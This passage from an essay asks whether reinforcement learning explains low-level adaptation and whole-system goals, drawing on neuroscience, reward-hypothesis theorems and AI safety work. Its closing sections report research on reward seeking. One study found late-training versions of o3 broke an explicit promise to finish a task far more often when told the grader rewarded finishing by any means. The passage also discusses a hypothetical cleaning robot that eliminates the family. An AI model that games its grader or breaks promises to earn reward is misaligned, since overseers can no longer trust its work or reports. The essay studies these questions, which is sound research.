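The receptors' adaptation isn't RL, but the way the bacterium swims looks much more like it. *E. coli* swims fairly straight, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If the nutrient concentration is rising, it waits longer before tumbling again. A rising concentration indicates that the direction is good, but not which direction is best. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that the cell's own turns also affect what it senses next.

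But it keeps a good direction for only a few seconds and is no better at finding food afterwards. This is trial and error without learning, since RL requires a lasting change in the policy.

### Errors that show how to correct them

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to make movements accurate. Each of its Purkinje cells, the neurons that carry the output of its cortex, receives thousands of ordinary inputs and one powerful input called a climbing fibre. According to a long-standing theory, the climbing fibre signals an error, which changes the connections that were active just before it. A common simplification is:

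wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

The error has a direction, unlike a reward. If your hand lands 8° too far to the left, you need to correct it by 8° to the right, but you wouldn't know which way to correct if you learned only that you missed. Different climbing fibres also serve different parts of the cerebellum, so the brain doesn't have to work out from a single score which movement went wrong.

In 1999, Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum specialises in learning from errors, the cortex in learning from patterns in its inputs, and the basal ganglia in learning from reward. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that receive much of its dopamine. If Doya is right, RL is one kind of adaptation among several, as Loosemore says.

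### Two ways to correct a reach

*Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) separated reward-based learning from error-based learning in the same movement. Volunteers held a robotic handle under a screen and tried to send a cursor through a target. The experimenters rotated the cursor's path by another 1° every 40 trials, up to 8°, so the volunteers had to reach to one side to hit the target. One group saw the cursor throughout. Another group didn't see it and found out only whether they had hit the target, which exploded on the screen if they had.

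Both groups adapted by about the same amount, 7.6° with the cursor and 7.5° without it. But the group that learned only from hits and misses made more variable movements, as we would expect from people searching for a reward. Their learning also carried over less when they later reached for targets in other directions.

The groups also differed in where they felt their hands had been. Izawa and Shadmehr asked volunteers to point with the left hand to where the right hand had crossed the target area. After adaptation, the estimates of those who had seen the cursor had shifted by 8.8°, while the other group's had barely changed. Visible errors had changed how the brain predicted the results of its movements, but reward had changed only which movement people chose.

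A third group saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, and their results fell between those of the other two. In a model fitted to their movements, sensory errors accounted for about 4.5° of the adaptation and reward for about 3.3°. With the cursor visible throughout, the figures were 7.8° and 0.3°.

The gradual rotation was important for the volunteers who learned from reward. The target was only 6° wide, so a straight reach would have missed if the experimenters had introduced the full 8° rotation at once. These volunteers would then have had no reward to learn from until a stray movement hit the target, which is the same problem as with the 20-press lock.

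These results leave open exactly how the brain learns from reward. Temporal-difference learning is one possible explanation, but *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* (2014) reproduces the findings for a single target with a model that strengthens successful actions without estimating their value.

In *Sensory prediction errors, not performance errors, update memories in visuomotor adaptation*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2018) found that learning from sensory errors can continue even when it makes people less successful. They rotated the cursor's path and told volunteers to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target. The strategy worked, but the reaches then drifted away from the main target. The brain seems to have expected the cursor to go where the person aimed, so it kept correcting a sensory error even though the cursor was hitting the target. Learning based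 only on hits would not explain this drift.

The two kinds of learning also differ once the rotation stops. *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations* (2023) reports that people who had learned from sensory errors showed a pronounced aftereffect, meaning they kept compensating for the rotation after it had stopped. People who had learned from reward showed a smaller aftereffect.

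### Dopamine that ignores reward

Learning rules that depend on dopamine are harder to classify. In the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, a connection remains open to change for a short time after it has been active. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine could enlarge such connections in slices of mouse brain, but only if it arrived within about two seconds of the activity. Theorists often write this kind of rule as:

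wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × d × eᵢ

Here eᵢ measures how recently and strongly the connection was active, and d is how far dopamine is above or below its usual level. If α is 0.1 and eᵢ is 0.5, a d of 1 raises the weight by 0.05 and a d of −1 lowers it by 0.05.

If d is a reward prediction error, the rule is a form of RL. This error is a single number that rates what the neurons have just done, and only repeated trials can show which connections contributed to the reward. But the formula would work the same way if d measured something else.

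In one part of the striatum, dopamine apparently acts as a teaching signal that doesn't depend on reward value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, taught mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the rear end, or tail, of the striatum rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recording, but didn't change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected.

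Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. Let P be the predicted probability that the mouse will go left after a certain sound. If the mouse goes left, P changes as follows:

P ← P + α (1 − P)

When α is 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 rises to 0.55, so the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The calculation is the same whether or not the mouse finds water.

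The dopamine signal behaved as this account predicts. It shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds, even though the mice made the same movement. When the researchers triggered dopamine release at the moment of choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. Triggering it when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect, and the mice didn't seek out places where they received the stimulation.

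A simulated learner that used only action prediction errors couldn't learn the task, because it began by choosing at random and learned to keep doing so. A learner that used reward prediction errors succeeded, and one that used both learned faster. Mice that lacked dopamine neurons leading to the tail of the striatum also learned more slowly than normal mice.

The action prediction error therefore depends on what the mouse did, not on how good the action was, and it strengthens whatever the mouse repeats. This helps because reward learning has already made the mouse repeat the right choices. Dopamine in the region also responds to threats, so this account is incomplete. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that different neurons may produce the two responses.

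Other dopamine signals concern more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned which neutral cues went together, before any cue had been paired with a reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues too.

Doya's scheme has therefore held up better as a classification of learning than as an account of where in the brain each kind occurs. The basal ganglia receive teaching signals that are unrelated to reward, and Zhong and colleagues found reward prediction in the visual cortex. In 2017, Mark Wagner and colleagues reported that some neurons in the mouse cerebellum respond when the animal expects a reward. But sensory errors and rewards still affect reaching differently, even if neither kind of learning is confined to one region.

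| Mechanism | Evaluates without showing the correction | Depends on what the system did | Varies output and keeps what pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oja's rule | No | Yes | No |
| Sparse coding | No | Yes | No |
| Habituation in the sea slug | No | No | No |
| Homeostatic plasticity | No | Yes | No |
| Receptor adaptation in bacteria | No | Yes | No |
| Swimming in bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for seconds |
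| Reaching with visible errors | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Reaching with hits and misses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action prediction errors | No | Yes | No, keeps what is repeated |

### Could any optimised quantity be a reward?

Someone could object, in the spirit of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that all these mechanisms are RL under another description. Oja's neuron maximizes its average squared output within a limit on its weights, so we could call the squared output its reward. For sparse coding, the reward would be −E, and for a homeostatic neuron, closeness to the set level.

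These descriptions are true, but they describe what a mechanism achieves, not how it learns. An RL method could reach the same weights as Oja's neuron by changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that raised the average squared output. If we call both methods RL, we can no longer make several predictions that depend on the difference between them.

One difference concerns exploration. A system that learns from reward has to vary what it does, because it can't improve if every attempt is identical. Oja's rule needs varied inputs but no random variation in the neuron's response to them. This difference also explains why Izawa and Shadmehr's volunteers moved more variably when they could learn only from hits and misses.

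Learning from the value of E alone would also be slower. Olshausen and Field's program has 192 features of 256 pixels each, or 49,152 adjustable numbers, and every update shows which way to change all of them. A learner that received only E would have to change the numbers and see whether E fell. If it tested them one at a time, it would need about 49,000 tests to get the information in a single update. Izawa and Shadmehr's volunteers didn't face this disadvantage, because they had only one angle to adjust and the rotation grew slowly.

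If we redefine the reward as whatever the neurons are optimising, we also overlook what happens when an experimenter withholds the reward. A reward learner that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from, but the mice in Zhong and colleagues' corridors learned to tell the textures apart without a water reward. In the part of the monkey brain that corresponds to the tail of the striatum, learned associations can last more than 100 days without reinforcement.

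Wörgötter's *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control* describes a robot that at first backs away only after it touches an obstacle. Its range finder detects obstacles earlier, and a form of Hebbian learning connects this early signal to the same reaction. Eventually the robot turns away in time and no longer triggers the touch sensor. At that point the learning stops by itself.

Treating each touch as a reward of −1 would give the wrong prediction for a robot with a different reflex. If touching an obstacle made the robot push forward, Wörgötter's method would teach it to push forward earlier. A successful reward learner with a penalty for touching would learn to keep away, whatever its original reflex. Wörgötter also argues that maximising reward and minimising disturbance are usually "not equivalent", because many different paths can leave a robot undisturbed, but usually only one earns the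 highest reward.

### What remains of Loosemore's claim

Loosemore is right that low-level adaptation need not be RL. The best-understood ways of building feature detectors work without reward, and so do habituation, homeostatic plasticity and most learning from visible errors. A dopamine teaching signal does not by itself show that a circuit learns from reward. But some small mechanisms meet all the criteria for RL, including the one that corrected people's reaches when they knew only whether they had hit the target.

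The distinction does matter at this level, contrary to his claim. Izawa and Shadmehr used it to explain why people with basal ganglia disorders adapt almost normally in standard reaching experiments, where they can see their errors and hardly need reward. They also predicted that people with cerebellar damage might still be able to correct their movements if given suitable rewards.

Amanda Therrien and colleagues tested this in 2016 with patients whose cerebellums were damaged. When the experimenters matched the difficulty to their recent performance, the patients learned to correct their reaches from hits and misses and retained the correction. They didn't retain it when they learned from visible errors instead. Distinguishing between these kinds of adaptation gives therapists a reason to choose one kind of feedback over the other.

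## Does reinforcement learning matter only if it explains the whole of intelligence?

Therapists can use the difference between reward learning and error learning even if reward explains little else about the mind. According to Loosemore's fourth premise, RL deserves special notice only if it explains intelligence as a whole, which implies that this use is unremarkable. Some researchers believe that reward can explain intelligence as a whole.

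### One reward, many abilities

Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis is that intelligence serves to maximise reward. Their example is a squirrel whose reward is being less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. Pursuing one goal therefore takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence.

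Silver and colleagues propose that abilities appear as by-products of pursuing almost any ordinary goal in a complicated world. This goes further than saying that a designer can always get a particular behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for each object it names correctly. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and eventually build a corporation. A 2025 course at McGill University presents their paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single problem that covers all of intelligence.

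Silver and colleagues are more cautious about their separate conjecture that an agent could acquire these abilities by trial and error. They give no guarantee about the experience it would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also leave open how to build the agent, which they call the central question of the field.

The pebble collector shows how far apart the hypothesis and the conjecture are. Suppose it can either gather 100 pebbles a day on a beach, or spend a year setting up a company, collecting nothing, and then receive a million pebbles a day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, staying on the beach is worth 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000. Setting up the company is worth 0.99³⁶⁵ × 1,000,000 / (1 − 0.99), or about 2.55 million. An agent that maximised its reward would choose the company. But to an agent that relied on trial and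 error alone, each day away from the beach would look like a loss of 100 pebbles, and it would have no evidence that the company was better until it had got through the whole year at least once, doing nearly everything right.

Silver and colleagues reply to such worries that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can predict what it will observe, plan with those predictions and watch other agents. A pebble collector that had seen companies grow might well start one, but it would then owe much of its success to what it had learned without reward.

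### Why an ability exists and how it arises

According to Silver and colleagues, reward gives a deeper understanding of an ability because it explains why the ability exists. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs, for example, because crocodiles might eat it. Biologists call this an ultimate explanation. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism, such as which cells in the eye and brain respond to a crocodile.

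An ultimate explanation can be correct and still reveal little about the mechanism. Hunger explains why a squirrel benefits from remembering where it hid its nuts, but not how its brain stores the locations or whether it learned this skill or was born with it. A robot squirrel could serve the same purpose with a satellite receiver and a list of coordinates.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the reward explanation is also circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

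This criticism applies to the broadest version of the hypothesis, which is close to true by definition. It is weaker against claims about particular abilities, because we can define memory or language without mentioning reward. Whether a squirrel needs a good memory to avoid hunger is a factual question, and the answer could be no. *E. coli* bacteria reproduce very successfully without planning or talking. Silver and colleagues could reply that a bacterium has few senses and few possible actions, so it needs fewer abilities in its environment. That reply is reasonable, but it shifts part of the explanation from the reward to the body and the environment.

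Roitblat also warns against assuming that every ability has a purpose. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where its arches meet. The spandrels are beautifully decorated, but they exist because the architect chose arches, not to provide a surface for decoration. Some mental abilities may likewise be side effects of others. To show that hunger explains a squirrel's memory, a biologist would need a prediction that could fail, for example that squirrels with nuts available all year remember hiding places less well.

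### Does reward only select?

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can only select among behaviours that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Even in the behaviourists' laboratories, much of the behaviour existed before any reward. Pigeons peck at an illuminated key in a dark box without any reward, so they looked easy to train when the task was pecking a key. AlphaZero's designers similarly gave it the legal moves, a search method and an opponent to practise against.

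Roitblat is right about elementary actions, but not always about combinations of them. A learner at the 20-press lock can press both buttons from the start but has never produced the full combination. When every correct press earns a reward, each round of selection changes what the learner does next, so later rounds can select among behaviours that did not exist at the beginning. Without those intermediate rewards, Roitblat's objection fully applies.

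A reader commenting below the article replies that nobody believes brains start out blank. Survival and reproduction shaped the inherited mechanisms that make learning from reward possible, so a kind of selection also produced much of what learning starts from. But evolution is not learning within a lifetime, and an engineer who wanted to copy only learning within a lifetime would still need another source for those mechanisms. The commenter also accepts that people learn a great deal by association without any reward.

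### Several goals, one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that intelligence may involve maximising reward but deny that the reward can be a single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social life. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of such objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises don't get the highest score under any choice of weights.

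Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways, which we score out of 10 for speed and for quietness:

| Way of working | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and loud | 10 | 0 |
| Slow and silent | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and quietness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the robot never chooses the moderate way, even if the family likes it best.

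But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward at the end of the day is the lower of the two scores, the moderate way earns 4 and the others earn 0. So the example counts against weighted sums, not against single numbers in general.

Strict priorities are a harder case. Suppose the family wants the robot never to risk hurting a child for the sake of cleanliness. The designer could make hurting a child as bad as losing a million clean plates. The robot would still accept a one-in-ten-million risk in return for one more clean plate, because the expected penalty is only 0.1 plates. A larger penalty lowers the risk the robot will accept but doesn't reduce it to zero.

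Vamplew and colleagues also point out that separate rewards help when priorities change. If a baby arrives and quietness matters more, a robot that kept separate records of speed and noise can re-evaluate its options at once, while one that saw only a combined score can't. But an agent can also get this advantage by learning to predict features of the world. The simulated maze agents with a successor representation could evaluate a new reward immediately, although they received their rewards as single numbers.

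Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single number is enough for some abilities, including learning, imitation and the development of a basic language. They doubt that it could account for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing that person's trust. They also argue that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness but produces animals with many goals. Even for salt, an animal has separate signals from taste, eating and the concentration of its blood. However, an animal that is both hungry and in pain still has to choose one action, so its signals must jointly affect that choice, whether or not the brain ever combines them into one number.

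### Goals that no reward can express

Mathematicians can study part of this dispute through the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed long before *Reward is enough*. It is the claim that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. The hypothesis concerns which goals we can express as rewards, whereas *Reward is enough* concerns the abilities that come from pursuing a reward.

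Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants a learner, Bob, to do and then looks for a reward that will make him do it. They restrict her to Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action. They prove that for some tasks no such reward exists.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the simple example of always going in the same direction. Suppose Bob passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Turning left earns a in the first room and c in the second, while turning right earns b and d. Alice wants left–left and right–right to be equally good and both mixed routes to be worse. But the rewards always satisfy:

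(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c)

If the two consistent routes each earn the highest possible total, M, the two mixed routes must also average M. Neither mixed route can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M, and Bob has no reason to avoid them.

Alice can solve this problem by including Bob's first turn in the description of his situation and rewarding a second turn that matches it. The limit therefore depends on what the reward can take into account. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable Markov reward for a task in a given environment or show that none exists.

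*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives another example, which is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only best policy, because the value of an even mixture is the average of the three pure choices and can't exceed the best of them. But in a real game, a simple reward for winning can favour unpredictable play if the opponent notices patterns. Silver and colleagues make the same point about environments that contain other agents.

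Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The goal ranks any two outcomes or treats them as equal | Valuing justice and mercy but finding them impossible to compare |
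| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both carry the same chance of getting C instead | Keeping average breakages below a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety strictly before cleanliness |
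| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that experience | Always going in the same direction |

The factor in the last condition becomes the discount rate, which can differ from one experience to another. If experience t comes before history h, the value u of the whole is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

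Going in the same direction breaks the last condition because changing the first turn reverses which second turn is better. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove a difference, but can't reverse it.

A limit on average breakages conflicts with independence for a less obvious reason. Suppose the kitchen robot should clean as many plates as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Plan A cleans 50 and breaks one. Plan B cleans 100 and breaks two, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all. On average, it then cleans 25 plates and breaks half a plate with A, and cleans 50 and breaks one with B. B is now within the limit and therefore better, even though the coin toss gives both plans the same chance of being cancelled.

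This could be evidence that rewards are too limited or that the breakage rule is a strange goal. Once the coin has landed and the robot knows it will work, the rule applied to that day favours A again. Bowling and colleagues say their result doesn't simply confirm or refute the reward hypothesis. If rational goals must meet the five conditions, the hypothesis is true of all rational goals. Someone who thinks justice and mercy are incomparable has a reason to reject it.

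If a reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. The reward for each step is then the change in the value of the history so far. But a limited agent may be unable to remember that history or calculate the reward. Even when a goal is easy to express, learning the behaviour can be almost impossible, and none of these results shows how much experience an agent would need.

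### The robot that gets rid of the mess

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might never learn to discuss mess with children. It could instead keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the whole family. The designer has to provide constraints in advance, because a robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

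This is a strong objection to building a household robot with one simple reward. It is much weaker against the hypothesis about intelligence, since a robot would need perception and planning even to empty a house. The objection also suggests that the choice of reward is extremely important, which hardly fits Loosemore's view of reward as one adjustable number among thousands.

Glukhov finds further counterexamples in economics. A typical innovator can expect little or no profit, and a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than legal work would have paid. Silver and colleagues could reply that an innovator's brain also rewards pride or a sense of calling. But unless someone can identify that reward without inferring it from the choice it is supposed to explain, this reply repeats the mistake that Chomsky found in Skinner.

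### Necessary, but not sufficient

Many people who reject the strongest claim for RL don't accept Loosemore's conclusion either. One middle position is that RL is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Silver and colleagues give the best reasons for thinking it necessary. Learning to predict the world doesn't tell an agent what to do in it, and imitation mostly teaches what others have already done. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts probably wouldn't show an agent how to build a nut harvester.

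These arguments show that an agent needs some way to rank its options, but it might not have to learn that ranking from reward. A programmer can give a planner a goal and a model of the world. A language model trained only to predict text can follow a request by predicting what a helpful expert would write. Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that RL might be necessary in another sense, because any system that could achieve every possible goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly. If so, such a system would have to solve the RL problem, but that wouldn't mean it had to use an RL method.

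### Choosing among learned ideas

According to a second middle position, other kinds of learning build concepts and skills, and reward selects among them. This position incorporates Roitblat's point that reward needs material to work on. One of Loosemore's commenters proposed a mind of this kind, and DreamerV3 resembles it.

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose dividing an agent into a curator, which maintains a library of knowledge, and an executor, which uses the library to earn rewards on particular tasks. In their example, the agent has to play a series of melodies. It already has small programs for moving up or down a scale and for repeating a pattern. After learning to play an arpeggio (the notes of a chord played one after another), it can combine the arpeggio program with the repetition program to make a repeated arpeggio, which may help with a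 later melody.

The curator doesn't judge a library by the latest task's reward. It prefers libraries that it could change in many different but predictable ways, which Zhou and colleagues measure as:

diversity of possible new libraries − uncertainty about the result of each change

Suppose the curator chooses among four changes with equal probability, and each reliably leads to a different library. The diversity is 2 bits and the uncertainty is 0 bits, so the score is 2 bits. If every change instead led to one of the four libraries at random, the uncertainty would also be 2 bits, so the score would be 0.

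The design gives external reward a smaller role, but the curator's objective is still to maximise a score, which Zhou and colleagues call an intrinsic reward. Their proposal is therefore an alternative to training an agent only on task rewards, not to reward maximisation itself.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a related arrangement with several levels of optimisation. A company can plan its work internally, without a market between its departments, but it still has to survive in the outside market. Profit and loss help determine which companies stay in business, but they don't explain how a company designs its products. A slow and crude signal can therefore matter a great deal without explaining the details.

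### The part that sets the goals

A third middle position is that reward matters mainly because it determines what an agent wants. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is its clearest advocate. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises his view that such systems would learn models of the world and have an explicit reward function, whose design would be critical to making them safe. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that few researchers think hard about how to design reward functions, and dismisses the existing proposals by Silver, Sutton and LeCun as flawed.

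Someone may practise singing because they like the idea of singing well. In a discussion below Byrnes's essay, which is also called *Reward is not enough*, one commenter objected that this person is pursuing an imagined future rather than a reward signal. Byrnes replied that the two tend to blend together in an agent that plans with a learned model. Past rewards can give the idea of singing well a high value, and the agent can then plan towards it before any further reward arrives.

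Abel and colleagues mention a distinction between rewards that define a task and rewards that make it easier to learn. DreamerV3's rewards for items on the way to a diamond were mostly of the second kind. They helped because the designers already knew the route, so some of the credit for the result belongs to the designers' knowledge. A reward of 1 for winning at chess only defines the task, and the program has to discover how to win for itself.

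### Removing the reward and removing the rest

We can test how much a system's performance depends on reward by removing the reward, then restoring it and removing the components that support it, such as pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to providing both comparisons. RL raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without pretraining, it would almost never have earned a reward, so its score would presumably have stayed near 0.

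Removing the reward therefore lowers the score by about 62 points, and removing the pretraining lowers it by about 78. These losses add up to 140 points, more than the full system's score of 77.9, so they can't be shares of a total. They overlap because each part makes the other more effective. How much we credit to each part also depends on which we add first. If we start with pretraining, we credit it with 15.6 points and reward with the other 62.3. Reward adds nothing by itself, so if we start with it, we credit pretraining with the whole score. Loosemore's claim that the extra machinery is "where all the action was happening" relies on this second way of counting.

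The effect of removing the reward also depends on when it is removed. AlphaZero needs a reward to learn chess but can play without one after training. Someone who tested only the trained program might wrongly conclude that reward had nothing to do with its skill.

An experimenter should also try changing the reward, as with the kitchen robots rewarded for clean or broken plates, because removing it alone doesn't show what it directs a system to do. If a result stays the same when the reward is removed or changed, the machinery explains nearly all of it, as with the mice that learned to distinguish textures with or without water. Glukhov describes a similar case in economics. In some simulated markets, traders with almost no intelligence still produce believable behaviour, which he attributes to the rules of trading.

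How much of human movement learning is RL depends on what the person can see, and it can differ even between two versions of one task. Izawa and Shadmehr's volunteers relied almost entirely on sensory errors when they could see the cursor, but on reward when they knew only whether they had hit the target.

Loosemore is right that one small RL circuit wouldn't make it plausible that a machine could build its own intelligence without a programmer, but his word "only" excludes partial mechanisms that still matter. A partial mechanism matters if changing it changes something we care about, and how much it matters depends on what it controls. A thermostat is a tiny part of a heating system and doesn't explain how the boiler burns gas, but turning it up warms every room. Reward meets this condition in R1-Zero, although it explains very little of what the model knows.

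## Do the properties of reward learning carry over to the whole system?

In his last premise, Loosemore accepts that a mind may contain small mechanisms that learn from reward, but denies that their properties "bleed upward" into the goals of the whole mind. This premise depends on the idea that a part can affect a whole system without the system taking on the part's properties.

### Binary circuits and decimal programs

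Loosemore's analogy with a computer's binary circuits works because of the interface between the circuits and the programs. A program that adds up bills needs the circuits to add correctly, but it doesn't matter how they do it. Such a program could give the same totals on the Setun, a computer built by engineers at Moscow State University in 1958 that used digits with three possible values instead of two. Where binary affects a program's results, as in the tiny error in 0.1 + 0.2, programmers can avoid the problem by storing prices as whole numbers of cents.

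But reward learning changes the system it is part of, whereas binary circuits don't affect which programs people write for them. How far the change spreads depends on the interface. If the kitchen robot's planner is fixed and has the grip controller hold each item in turn, the controller's reward affects only the grip. If the planner instead learns from the record of which items the controller has held without dropping them, it may start to leave slippery wine glasses in the sink, although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

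A system that learns from reward might come to pursue reward as its goal, develop a habit of exploiting whatever measures its success, or change its character more broadly. Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### Reward as a shaper or a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent but does not generally become the agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

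His argument starts from how the learning works. When an agent adjusts its policy directly, a simple version of the update is:

θ ← θ + α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ (theta) is the network's weights, and A measures how much better than expected the action a turned out. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely in situation s. Reward affects only A, which determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network can choose its next action without receiving or representing A.

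Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever led to that result, such as recognising trash and finding the can. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened that behaviour. Turner expects that by the time the robot understands the button, it will already care about putting trash away. The robot could then foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, which would give it a reason not to. This last step is speculative because it assumes foresight and a settled goal.

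One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their goal. Training also favors wanting reward no more than wanting something that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward exactly when trash lands in the can, it will score the same whether it wants the reward or wants the trash in the can. This reply shows that agents won't necessarily want reward, but not that they are unlikely to.

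Another objection, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, came from the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of RL algorithms do aim at reward. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. MuZero, by contrast, estimates the future reward from different moves before choosing one, so reward affects its choices as well as its training. But it chooses based on the reward its model predicts, and the model can be wrong.

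A further problem is that language models learn about rewards and graders before RL begins. If a model already reasons about what a grader will reward, RL can strengthen that reasoning from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary RL alone won't produce them.

*Two notions of a goal* clarifies part of this dispute by separating the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure used to judge it in training. Once training ends, the measure stops changing the agent. People never stop learning, so they pursue goals while such a measure is still shaping them. A language model that no longer receives rewards is therefore a poor guide to an agent that learns continually, such as the one Oak Lab hopes to build.

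### Which goals reward leaves behind

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested what agents pursue after RL when their surroundings change. The researchers trained simulated agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object each, and 96 then had a second round of training with either the same goal or a different one. The researchers then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

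The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted the agent's usual choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. After training on a second goal, agents were still somewhat drawn to features that only their first goal had.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the weights for its colour and shape. In the simplest case, training on a goal raises both weights equally until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and every weight starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 1, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond:

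| Feature | After training on the red cross | After further training on the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent would prefer the cross, even though it learned to seek diamonds more recently. If the chance of choosing an object is a logistic function of the difference in value between the two, the agent would choose the cross about 62% of the times it reached either object. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others.

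Red limits what the agent learns about diamonds, much as the noise limited what Kamin's rats learned about the light. Brown and Young took some of their inspiration from Rescorla's work on associative learning. In this case, a property of the learning process appears at a higher level, in the pattern of the agent's goals.

However, a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the effect of order is fairly small. They also used only one kind of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent once. The results support Turner's point that an agent can come to pursue things that accompanied the reward, but they can't show whether an agent would prefer the reward itself, because the agents never had that choice in the mazes.

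### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to giving language models that choice. They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

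| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

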